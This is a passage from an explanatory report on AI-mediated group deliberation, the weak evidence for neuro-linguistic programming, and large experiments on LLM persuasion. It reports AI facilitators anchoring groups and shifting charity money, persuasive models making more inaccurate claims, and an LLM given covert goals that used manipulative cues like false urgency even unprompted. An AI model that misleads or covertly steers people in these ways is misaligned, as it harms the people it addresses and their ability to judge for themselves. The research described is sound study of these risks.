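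The choice of rule can change which statement wins. For example, three residents rank statement P first, Q second and R third, while two rank R first, Q second and P third. P beats both Q and R by three votes to two, so it wins, although two residents like it least. Q is nobody's last choice, and it would win under a rule that considered only the least satisfied resident. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that a predecessor of the Habermas Machine tried rules ranging from equal weight for everyone to considering only the most dissenting member. More training data can't settle which rule is right, so an organiser should at least tell the group which one is in use.

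The participants knew that an algorithm had produced the statements, so the machine did well on openness. The standard set by Klenk's account of manipulation is harder to meet, because the machine picks a statement for its expected approval and not for the quality of its reasons. The critique stage is the main protection, since it lets participants say what is wrong with a statement as well as vote on it. But they won't catch a false rumour that they all believe, and the machine does not check facts.

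### What the 2024 experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK and used Chinchilla, a model now several generations old. In one of them, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator, who earned a bonus for writing statements the others preferred. The others chose the machine's statement over the human's 56% of the time. These mediators were not professionals, and their statements did not go through a critique stage, so the result is weak evidence of how the machine compares with a skilled mediator. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the two kinds summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority view.

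Members' views also moved closer together. The researchers measured group agreement as the gap between the percentage of members on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60. The score rose by about 8 points on average after discussions through the machine. It did not change in comparison groups, where people read and rated each other's opinions without mediation. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly in rounds where the human mediator's statement had won. The benefit may therefore come from collecting private opinions and working on a shared text, whoever writes it.

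The initial majority grew more often (in 29–32% of rounds) than the minority did (in 20–26%). But the drafts gave minority opinions their share of weight. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so criticising a draft seems to have helped them. This measure doesn't account for how much each person has at stake, however. If four residents from across town disagreed with one who lives beside the shelter, it would treat them only as a majority of four and a minority of one.

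The team then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who were demographically representative of the UK. Separate groups tended to shift in the same direction on some questions. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. Either good discussion or slanted drafts could produce this pattern. The researchers checked whether groups moved further towards a position when their statements leaned that way, and found no significant link. That is reassuring, but the check only measured how far a text leaned towards "agree" or "disagree". It could easily miss slant that comes from which considerations a text mentions.

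*Computation and Deliberation*, a reply to the work in Communications of the ACM, argued that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. The machine's developers, Tessler and colleagues, partly agree. In their 2026 paper, they accept that people who never meet have little chance to build trust, which may matter more in resolving a conflict than in drafting a document. They add that members could misstate their opinions to sway the result, and that the predicted rankings may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. In a very large group, seeking approval might produce bland statements with little content. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, then combining the tables' statements in stages so that people could check the text at each one.

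A group statement can record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. The 2026 paper recommends this form for setting up a later vote or negotiation, and it would suit the tenants without heating. A statement that both sides want the boiler mended by Friday but disagree about who should pay would be less soothing than one about a fresh start, but it would still include the tenants' grievance.

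### A facilitator that moved money without improving agreement

Later research has put AI facilitators into live conversations. For *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), Parisi, Thain and colleagues asked 879 people in groups of three to help divide $7,200 among nine real charities. In each of three rounds, members privately split a budget among three of the charities, discussed the split by text for five minutes and then privately split the budget again. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence over where the money went.

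The first study, with 204 people, compared three AI models. The second, with 675 people, compared having no facilitator with having one of two kinds of facilitator. One kind mainly summarised the discussion, and the other followed a set of principles for dealing with common failures, such as a group settling on an answer before anyone had given a reason.

Neither kind produced a statistically significant gain in consensus. There wasn't much room for one, since the typical group already scored 91 out of 100 for agreement after its first discussion. A town quarrelling over a shelter would start much lower, so facilitators might still help there. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and often said that it made the discussion more inclusive. The transcripts didn't support this, since turns were shared about as unequally as before and people wrote slightly fewer messages. In the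 first study, one model averaged 539 words per discussion, while the three people in the group averaged 116 between them.

The facilitators also changed where the money went. With the principles-based facilitator, the average share for the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower than in discussions without a facilitator, and with the summarising one it was 3.8 points lower. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis. It involved eighteen comparisons, covering nine charities and two facilitators, but even allowing for that number, differences this large would rarely arise by chance (p < 0.001).

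The transcripts suggest that the women's charity lost money because a member would propose an unusual split, the facilitator would repeat it in a summary, and everyone would then treat the figure as a reference point. Nobody had told the facilitator to take money from the charity, so accounts of manipulation that require intent would not cover this case, even though the charity was harmed. Participants also reported more trust in the process under the same conditions, so an organiser can't rely on that trust as evidence that nobody steered them.

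A more restrained facilitator may avoid some of this. People had complained that facilitators following hand-written instructions were pushy and paid uneven attention to members. Liu and colleagues instead had an LLM work out its own rules from transcripts of earlier discussions. Under these rules, it stayed silent while people were talking productively, and asked questions instead of offering figures that might anchor the group. It took 25% fewer turns and used 29% fewer words than the earlier facilitators. Participants reported less friction (1.42 versus 1.60 on a five-point scale), and the rates of agreement did not differ significantly. The two sets of discussions came from separate studies, without random assignment between them, so differences between the participants may explain part of the improvement.

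### When AI agents join as members

An AI system can also influence a group without having a special role in it. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (September 2026), Chen, Liu and colleagues varied how many members of 24-member groups were AI agents. Over 40 rounds, members met in random pairs and each wrote a sentence describing the same abstract shape. They then saw their partner's sentence and earned more the closer the two were in meaning. The people knew that a partner might be an AI, but not which partners were. The researchers measured consensus as the average similarity of the final descriptions.

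| AI agents in the group | People in the group | Final consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.59 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.73 |

A few agents seem to have helped people agree, while larger numbers hindered agreement. Groups with a large majority of agents did reach agreement, but on different descriptions. With three agents, the group settled on descriptions with words such as "rabbit" and "sit". With eighteen, it settled on words such as "triangle" and "square". The agents started with similar descriptions and changed them little, while the people adapted more.

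People in the groups with more agents agreed less with the final description, even when the group had converged strongly. They also tended to think the AI had driven the result, though this fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). People were generally less willing to adopt a description when they thought an AI had written it, but this reluctance disappeared in the group with eighteen agents, where they appear to have gone along with a norm they did not much like.

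The experiment had only one group at each level, and the last had only six people, so another set of groups might have produced a different pattern. Participants also had no reason to care how the group described a shape, whereas residents do care about a shelter. The experiment is still a warning against adding AI participants to "enrich" a discussion. The agents had no instructions to lead and didn't argue for anything. Agents that hid that they were AI and worked together could deliberately exploit the same pull towards the group's norm.

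### Signs that a facilitator is choosing the outcome

Members can find most of these signs in the facilitator's instructions or the transcript, so they should ask to see both. Any one sign may have an innocent explanation.

- The instructions name a result. "Help residents discuss the shelter" leaves the outcome open, and "help residents accept the shelter" does not.
- The facilitator asks only one side to justify itself. Members can count its challenges to each side, allowing for how much each side wrote.
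- A figure or proposal that one person mentioned once becomes the starting point for everybody.
- Objections turn into feelings. "There are no staff after midnight" goes in, and "some residents feel anxious" comes out.
- The discussion can end only in agreement, with no way to reject the statement, record a dissent or stop.
- The facilitator announces a consensus while several members have yet to speak.
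- The organiser's only evidence of fairness is that participants enjoyed the process.
- Nobody will say how many of the participants are human.
- Groups that began with different opinions keep arriving at the result the organiser wanted. Good arguments can do this too, so the useful comparison is with similar groups that discussed the question without the facilitator.

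## Neuro-linguistic programming: what it claims and what tests found

A message can be unfair without being effective, so anyone who writes, buys or fears one also needs to know which techniques work. Neuro-linguistic programming, a set of communication techniques from the 1970s, has a bigger reputation than most. Practitioners call it NLP, which also stands for natural language processing, the field of computing that produced LLMs. The shared abbreviation complicates literature searches. Passmore and Rowson (2019), in *Neuro-linguistic-programming*, got 19,154 results when they searched for peer-reviewed papers on "NLP", but only 224 after adding the full name.

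Richard Bandler and John Grinder, who invented neuro-linguistic programming, began by watching therapists they considered outstanding, including Fritz Perls, Virginia Satir and the hypnotist Milton Erickson. They believed these therapists succeeded through shared habits that anyone could learn and use in any kind of communication. They presented the habits in *The Structure of Magic* (1975) and *Frogs into Princes* (1979).

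Bandler and Grinder got their ideas from watching experts, which is a reasonable way to find ideas worth testing, but they published them as established facts without testing them. The system still sold well. NHS organisations in the UK spent £802,468 on it in the three years to 2009, according to figures that Passmore and Rowson repeat. More than 700 staff took the training, three quarters of them administrators or managers.

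### The claims, and which of them could appear in writing

The central claim of neuro-linguistic programming is that each person thinks mainly in one sense, usually sight, hearing or bodily feeling. Bandler and Grinder called this the primary representational system. Someone who says "I see your point" supposedly thinks in pictures, and someone who says "that sounds right" supposedly thinks in sounds. A speaker who uses words that match the listener's preferred sense is supposed to win trust, and through it influence.

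| Technique | The claim | Could a written message use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the preferred sense | Words and eye movements show which sense a person thinks in | Only by guessing from what the person has written |
| Matching sensory words | Using the listener's kind of word builds trust | Yes |
| Reading eye movements | The direction of a glance shows what kind of thought a person is having | No |
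| Mirroring | Copying someone's posture, voice or phrasing builds rapport | Only the phrasing |
| Anchoring | A touch, gesture or word that accompanies a feeling can later bring it back | Loosely, by repeating a phrase or image |
| Reframing | Changing the context or meaning of something changes how people respond to it | Yes |
| Suggestive phrasing | Vague or leading sentences get a suggestion past a listener's resistance | Yes |

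Even if the central claim were true, it would be of little use in a letter to 20,000 residents, because visual words would suit some readers and jar with others. Only a chatbot that talked to each resident separately could try to match them all, and it could not see the eye movements that NLP practitioners use to identify a person's preferred sense.

Suggestive phrasing deserves more attention from reviewers of drafts. The phrase "As you come to see how safe the shelter will be" assumes the shelter will be safe and prompts the reader to picture it. Whether or not such phrasing has any special power, the council ought to support the claim of safety with evidence.

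### Whether people have a preferred sense

Matching depends on knowing which sense a person prefers. In 1982 Gumm, Walker and Day compared three ways to identify this preference in 50 women, all right-handed because the theory is supposed to hold only for right-handed people. They counted the sensory words each woman used in an interview, gave her a questionnaire and filmed her eyes while she answered 20 questions. They measured agreement between the methods with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two methods agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree.

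Agreement (kappa) was −0.05 between words and questionnaire, 0.01 between eyes and questionnaire, and 0.10 between eyes and words. None of these values differed significantly from zero. Most of the women seemed to prefer feeling when judged by their words, but hearing when judged by their eyes. A practitioner who matched a woman's preference according to one method would often have mismatched it according to another.

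The psychologist Christopher Sharpley reviewed the research on neuro-linguistic programming in 1984 and 1987. Passmore and Rowson report that he found little support in 15 studies for the idea that people have a preferred sense, and positive evidence for the system as a whole in only six of 44 papers.

Witkowski took a larger sample in *Thirty-Five Years of Research on Neuro-Linguistic Programming* (2010). He started from a database that the system's own supporters maintained and often cited. Of its 315 articles, 63 had appeared in journals on a recognised index. Clark, who read the paper before publication, reports in *NLP* that 33 of those were relevant empirical studies. Eighteen of the 33 (54.5%) did not support the system's claims. Clark counts nine of the rest as supportive and six as uncertain, while Passmore and Rowson reverse those two figures. On either count, fewer than a third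 of the studies supported the claims.

Counting studies this way gives weak ones the same weight as strong ones. Here that probably makes NLP look better supported than it is, because Clark reports that the unfavourable studies were much more rigorous and that many favourable ones had no control group. A supporter later accused Witkowski of not disclosing that he co-owned a training company that used a different approach. That is a fair reason to check his judgements, but he did not choose which articles went into the database.

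### Tests of influence

The experiments most relevant to writing for a group tested whether matching wins people over. A few had positive results. Falzett (1981) arranged interviews with 26 right-handed students and used their eye movements to decide which sense each preferred. Students whose interviewers used matching words rated them as more trustworthy. In Hammer (1983), trainee counsellors talked to students about dormitory life and either matched or avoided the kind of sensory word each student had just used. Students found the matching counsellors more empathic, by roughly 0.6 standard deviations.

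In both experiments, however, the interviewers knew whom they were matching. Falzett's interviewers had also learned the theory, so they had reason to expect a better response from the students they matched. They may have smiled more or spoken more warmly to those students without noticing. Hammer discarded more than 28% of the interviews because the counsellors had not followed their instructions closely enough. Neither experiment measured whether anyone changed their mind.

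Researchers can rule out a warmer manner as the explanation by playing everyone the same recordings, each of which matches some listeners and mismatches others. Sharpley's 1984 review found the strongest support for the theory in experiments with live matching, like Hammer's, while those with standardised recordings did not support it. A letter or leaflet resembles a recording because its wording is fixed, and it also has no tone of voice. The evidence for matching is therefore weakest in the experiments most similar to a written message.

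The best-known official verdict came from a committee of the US National Research Council, which the Army had asked to assess a range of unusual techniques, including learning during sleep and psychokinesis. The preface to the committee's report, *Enhancing Human Performance* (1988), describes the Army's difficulty. Vendors typically presented these techniques as finished packages, supported by personal testimony instead of published experiments, and some senior officers vocally supported them.

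Neuro-linguistic programming was already widely used in the Army, and the committee's work on influence centred on it. According to *Enhancing Human Performance*, Swets and Bjork's 1990 summary of the project, the committee heard two briefings from an Army representative and commissioned a background paper on influence. Four people from the project also attended a workshop on the techniques and interviewed Bandler. The committee found little if any evidence for the system's assumptions or for its effectiveness as a strategy for social influence.

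The committee was judging existing evidence, so its conclusion shows only that the sellers had not made their case. A large trial that found no effect would have been a stronger finding. The committee did see promise in one part of the system, the idea of working out what experts do so that beginners can learn it. In a follow-up report, the National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), it recorded that the Army had become less interested in training officers to use neuro-linguistic programming.

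### Tests of therapy

Therapy research measures whether patients get better, which has little bearing on whether a leaflet changes minds. Sellers of NLP may still cite it as proof that NLP works. In 2012 Sturt and colleagues searched 1,459 titles for experiments on health and found ten that met their criteria. Five were randomised trials, and the other five compared the same patients before and after treatment, so those five could not separate the treatment's effect from ordinary recovery.

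The conditions included anxiety disorders, morning sickness, substance misuse and claustrophobia in MRI scanners. Sturt and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to recommend NLP for any health outcome. According to King's College London's *Little evidence for NLP in healthcare*, four of the ten studies referred only to "NLP techniques", so nobody could be sure what the patients had received.

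In a later randomised trial, Peng and colleagues (2015) gave stroke patients both neuro-linguistic programming and health education. Passmore and Rowson report that the treated patients differed from the control group in depression at first, but not at follow-up. Because the patients received both treatments, the trial could not show which one produced the temporary difference.

### Tests of lie detection

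Bandler and Grinder said that people look up to their right when they imagine a scene and up to their left when they remember one. Other practitioners then treated imagining as lying, and many people have heard that liars look up to their right and truthful people up to their left. *The Eyes Don't Have It* (Wiseman, Watt and colleagues, 2012) points out that Bandler and Grinder did not make this claim about lying.

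Wiseman and colleagues ran three studies of the popular version:

- Thirty-two right-handed people each gave one truthful and one false account of what they had done with a mobile phone. Quick looks to the upper right came at almost the same rate in both (0.044 a second when truthful and 0.047 when lying). Quick looks to the upper left were rarer during lies, as practitioners would predict, but not significantly so (p = 0.09).
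- Fifty other people watched 32 of the recordings and tried to spot the lies. The 21 who had learned the supposed pattern judged 16.3 correctly on average, and the 29 who had not learned it judged 16.6. Guessing would give 16.
- The researchers also coded 52 real public appeals for missing relatives. Strong evidence, such as possession of the murder weapon, showed that half of the speakers were lying. Liars and truth-tellers glanced to the upper right at the same rate.

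The samples were too small to rule out a slight link between lying and eye movements, but a slight link would be useless for catching a liar. The founders' original claim, that the direction of a person's gaze shows what kind of thought they are having, also did poorly in a study of 33 business students in Abu Dhabi by Ahmed (2013). For every kind of thought except visual memories, fewer than half of the students looked in the predicted direction. These results are a reason to doubt the theory behind matching sensory words, though they don't show writers how to persuade anyone.

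### What defenders say

Einspruch and Forman replied to the critics in 1985, arguing that all 39 of the studies they examined had faults, most often because the researchers had no training in the system or used methods that differed from real practice. A related complaint is that researchers tested techniques separately, whereas a skilled practitioner combines them and adjusts to the client.

The reply has some merit. Much of the early research consisted of single sessions with student volunteers, which are a poor guide to treatment by an experienced therapist. A package of techniques can also work even if none of them has a measurable effect alone.

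However, Bandler and Grinder made specific claims about individual parts of the method. They said that carefully watching a person's eyes would reveal that person's preferred sense, and a researcher with a camera can check that without being a therapist. If poor training makes unfavourable studies unreliable, it also weakens favourable ones such as Hammer's, in which the counsellors had 15 hours of training.

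Supporters could settle the matter with a randomised trial using practitioners they regard as fully trained. Passmore and Rowson found 40 peer-reviewed papers in a search for research on neuro-linguistic programming and coaching, and more than half were conceptual papers, literature reviews or book reviews. They were writing as critics, in a journal issue whose editors also invited the case in favour, but the shortage of trials doesn't depend on their opinion.

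A more favourable review, by Carey and colleagues in 2011, covered 111 studies in education and found that most supported neuro-linguistic programming. The review included individual cases and teachers' own reports, and few of its sources were peer-reviewed. Carey and colleagues called the result an interim finding.

The system is also vague. Its founders early on defined it as "the study of subjective experience", which could cover almost anything. When an experiment fails to support the system, a supporter can easily say that it did not test the real thing. Sharpley raised this possibility in the title of a 1987 review, asking whether the problem was unsupportive data or an untestable theory.

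The defenders' reply weakens the seller's case for using neuro-linguistic programming in AI-written messages. If psychologists who spent hours learning the techniques could not use them properly, an official who types a one-line instruction into a chatbot is unlikely to do better. A written message also cannot include posture, eye movements or tone of voice, so it can contain only isolated pieces of the method.

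### Why some parts may work anyway

Bandler and Grinder borrowed much of their material. Anchoring, for example, comes from hypnotherapy, as Scientific American notes. A borrowed technique may work for reasons unrelated to preferred senses. Similarly, if someone feels better after following a horoscope's advice to sleep more, the improvement is evidence that sleep helps, not that astrology works.

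Rapport is the clearest case. People tend to like those who share their attitudes, and they are more open to influence from people they like. But this matters mostly when little is at stake for them. In a 1981 experiment by Petty and colleagues, students heard arguments for a new university exam. Those who expected to sit it responded to the quality of the arguments, while those who would have graduated by then responded to the credibility of the source. Residents beside a proposed shelter are more like the first group, so a friendly tone probably won't make a weak argument persuasive to them.

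Copying someone's wording may help too. Muir and colleagues cite earlier evidence that deliberate word mimicry improves negotiation outcomes. They told pairs of people to mimic each other's words in an online negotiation, to see whether rapport, trust or liking might explain the benefit. Both negotiators were people, and the mimicry did not depend on anyone's preferred sense. The experiments in *The Cooperation Link* suggest that context matters, since mimicry went with success in negotiations between people of unequal power and in social conversations between equals.

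Mimicry can also backfire. In Discover's *Choose Your Words Wisely to Win a Negotiation*, the researcher Molly Ireland warns that matching another person's state of mind won't bring two people together if both are thinking about how to destroy each other. A chatbot that copied the language of two furious neighbours could easily make things worse. Trust doesn't always bring influence either. In negotiation experiments by Johnson (1971), people who warmly restated the other side's view were trusted more but won fewer concessions, possibly because they seemed about to give way.

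Reframing also needs its own evidence. A council that presents a shelter as a way to keep people out of doorways may persuade residents who had thought only about its cost. If it does, the council has learned that the point matters to them, but not whether they think in pictures.

Expectation can make even a useless technique look effective. Someone who has just paid for a course may listen more closely, speak with more confidence and remember the conversations that went well. The other person responds to the attention, and the speaker credits the technique. Written messages have the same problem, even without a smile or tone of voice. A press officer who believes in a new method may take more care over the draft, and colleagues who know about the method may judge the result more kindly.

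### What a buyer, a reader or a prompter should infer

None of the research described here involved AI-written messages. The reviews date from 2019 or earlier, before LLMs were widely used, and most of the experiments are decades older. This research therefore cannot show that the techniques would fail when a chatbot uses them, but it gives little reason to expect them to work, so a seller who claims they do needs new evidence.

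A buyer should ask which technique the seller means, what it is supposed to change and what the seller compared it with. A seller can't answer these questions with testimonials or lists of famous clients. RealKM's *How useful is neuro‐linguistic programming in organisational settings?* quotes a 2019 review in which Kotera and colleagues urged caution about claims for the workplace and asked for controlled experiments with follow-up. A fair test compares a message that uses the techniques with an equally careful one that doesn't, since almost any decent draft will beat a bad one. Without that comparison, the buyer may still be paying for good writing, but shouldn't pay extra because it is labelled neuro-linguistic programming.

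Readers who worry about being targeted needn't worry about sensory wording such as "Picture a safer street", because there is no good evidence that it bypasses anyone's judgement. It is more useful to check whether the message's unstated assumptions are true. A sender can still be at fault for using a technique that doesn't work. On Klenk's account, a council that chose its wording only for the effect it hoped to have would be indifferent to residents' reasons even if the wording had no effect.

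Someone who prompts a chatbot to "use NLP" may get a message about natural language processing, or one full of sensory words and leading sentences. If the message works, the prompter can't tell whether the techniques helped or the model just wrote clearly. A request for hypnotic or suggestive language may also produce claims the sender can't support. It would be better to ask for something specific, such as a plain answer to residents' main objection, and check that the answer is true.

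## Which persuasion techniques have measured effects in AI messages

Neuro-linguistic programming has little evidence behind it, but researchers have tested other techniques on tens of thousands of people, using LLMs to persuade them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest tests. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with one of 19 LLMs, and rated the statements again. The LLM was instructed to persuade them of a set position on one of 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but they stayed for an average of seven turns, or about nine minutes.

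Some participants read a 200-word message by the same model instead of talking to it. Conversation was more persuasive than the message, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5. Most of the evidence on technique comes from conversations like these, so a letter to residents will probably have a smaller effect than the studies measured. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people kept between 36% and 42% of the original shift.

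Larger models persuaded better, but only by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points. In another test, a second model trained to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade best picked the reply to send. This raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Senders, including fraudsters, therefore don't need the biggest model.

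### Facts did better than stories or shared values

The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions. The basic one told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Others told it to:

- present plenty of facts and evidence;
- tell stories;
- point out that other people, especially similar ones, agree;
- draw out the person's views before arguing, a method called deep canvassing;
- connect the position to the person's moral values;
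- use devices from parliamentary debate.

The eighth described all of these and let the model choose.

LLMs instructed to use facts moved people 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points they achieved with the basic instruction. Instructions to use deep canvassing or appeal to moral values were less persuasive than the basic instruction. Human canvassers have changed attitudes through long personal conversations at people's doors, so deep canvassing may work better for a person talking face to face than for an LLM communicating by text.

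Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across the eight instructions, the correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, though the plausible range was 0.05 to 0.99. The researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, so something else could account for some of the effect. For example, an instruction to use facts might also make a model sound more confident or more serious.

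### More persuasive models were often less accurate

A fact-checking LLM rated 81% of the claims accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. But the instruction to use facts lowered accuracy in the most persuasive models. For the newer GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction, nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

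Still, the evidence doesn't show that false claims persuade better than true ones. Telling one model to use made-up information made it no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Comparing all the conditions gives better evidence. Once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims, inaccurate ones gave no extra advantage. The inaccuracies may arise because a model that has to keep producing claims runs out of accurate ones. If so, a council that checked every claim in a message and deleted the false ones would make the message less persuasive, but only because it would contain fewer claims.

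### What tailoring adds

Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of tailoring AI arguments to each person. All three used people's stated reasons, and two also used details such as age and political party. Tailoring added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect on average, and never more than one point. Some other researchers have reported much larger effects, and others none.

In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), 820 people debated either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about them, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent afterwards were 81.7% higher than in debates between people. Without that information, the odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Both figures are relative to debates between people, so neither directly measures the effect of tailoring. The 81.7% figure could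 plausibly be as low as 26%, so the tailored and untailored versions may not have differed much.

Researchers who compared tailored AI messages directly with generic ones have often found little difference in persuasiveness. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no significant difference between tailored and generic political messages written by GPT-4. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive. But both teams tested particular ways of tailoring. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed with their critics that a result from one model and one style of prompt can't show that AI is unable to tailor well.

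The size of an effect also depends on which outcome researchers measure. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, tested political adverts matched to people's personalities. According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), studies found that people rated such adverts as slightly more persuasive. People can give an advert a higher rating without changing their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports experiments where a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust in it but had no consistent effect on their donations.

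Tailoring can also make a message less persuasive. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), an AI debater that used personal details did worse than a simple one, although a version that combined tailoring with statistics did better. In the cancer-charity experiments by Caffier and colleagues, tailored posts raised no more than generic ones in the first experiment. In the second, they raised 13.7% of each participant's ten-cent bonus, against 11.1% for generic posts. The LLM's posts were identical in both experiments, so the change must have come from the new human writers, the new participants or chance. In both experiments, people found LLM posts meant for a different kind of reader less persuasive than generic ones, so a sender who guesses residents' politics from their street risks persuading them less than a generic message would.

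An effect of half a point is hard to detect without a very large sample. Small studies will usually miss it, and those that find it will tend to overestimate it. Personal data also has less to add in a conversation, because even an "untailored" chatbot responds to what the person has just typed.

On this evidence, the council would probably gain little from adapting its language to each district. Message B also leaves out what each district would dislike, which none of these studies tested.

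### How AI compared with debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who argue for a living can also use facts effectively. They ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The first three measured attitudes to UK policies, and the models had instructions to rely on information. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

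| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About three hours of live practice | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research, on issues they chose | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 5.9 |

The best human persuaders could win £1,000. Forty-three of the debaters then returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI, reread their own conversations with scores attached, and saw what the AI would have written at any stage. Afterwards they used about 50% more checkable claims, but their one-point gain could have been due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

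The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its advantage and only tied with the coached debaters. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. People's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell about twice as far as their ratings of how enjoyable it was or how well it understood them.

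Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage comes from the quantity of information it can deliver. Across 13 groups of persuaders, some human and some AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. But the limit changed speed and length together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The number of claims also can't fully explain the differences in persuasive effect. The coached debaters' figures imply that they made fewer than five claims per conversation, yet they did as well as the slowed AI, which made 12.

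The setting also favoured the AI. Every conversation was in text, between strangers. The human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared answers or start typing until the other person had replied. A neighbour whom residents already trust, or a canvasser at the door, might do better than any of these experts.

The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero.

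### Getting people to act

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and the AI increased it by about 21p. The AI had a new instruction to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. When people received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

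In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had LLMs ask 14,779 UK adults to support real causes, including by signing a petition with their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, raising the share by 16.2 points. Helping people plan how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the strategies raised it most, by 23.7 points.

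All eight strategies worked, so a campaign that wants signatures may gain more from getting people to talk at all than from choosing the best technique. The conversations changed attitudes mostly among people who did not already support the cause, but produced signatures mostly among those who did. Facts about the shelter might therefore soften opponents' views without bringing more supporters to the public meeting. Both kinds of action took little effort, however, and getting someone to volunteer for a night shift would be a much harder test.

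### Why one average is not enough

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference in persuasiveness between LLMs and people. On average, LLMs were 0.02 SD more persuasive, but the true figure could have been slightly above or below zero. Individual results varied far more than chance would explain.

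The model, the format and the topic each made no significant difference on their own. When the researchers analyzed all three together, LLMs did better relative to human persuaders in conversations than in single messages, by 0.49 SD, and better on health than on politics, by 0.22 SD. GPT-4 models did better than Claude 3 models by 0.24 SD.

These figures may be unreliable because the calculation estimated six quantities from only 12 results. With so few results, such a calculation can easily fit chance features of particular studies. Hölbling and colleagues point out this problem, called overfitting. The calculation also made GPT-3 models look more persuasive than their successor, GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

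The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the average is weak evidence about current models. Format plausibly matters, since conversation did much better than a written message in the levers experiments, but Argyle and colleagues found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. For single messages, any advantage LLMs have over human writers may be small. In the two experiments by Caffier and colleagues, the average LLM post received 14.2% and 13.3% of the bonus, compared with 12.7% and 10.5% for the average human post.

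### Whether manipulative cues work

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind directly tested whether unfair techniques persuade better than fair ones, which none of the earlier results show. Their nine experiments covered public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal, such as getting someone to oppose a policy. In one version they also told it to use particular manipulative cues, and in the other they told it not to deceive anyone and did not mention cues. The control group had only the one-sided information cards.

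Another LLM then searched the public policy conversations for eight cues, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when the model had only the covert goal. The second figure may matter more to an honest sender, because nobody had asked for the cues. Participants exchanged messages with the model at least five times. If cues occurred independently from reply to reply, a conversation with five replies would have about a 37% chance of containing at least one.

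Using more cues did not reliably increase influence. On public policy, the model changed beliefs more often than the cards did, both with and without the instruction to use cues, and the two versions did not differ significantly. But in finance the instruction strengthened more people's existing beliefs, and in health it got more people to switch sides. The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where the version without the instruction did worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. Results in India differed from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a British council can't assume that a finding from another country applies to its residents.

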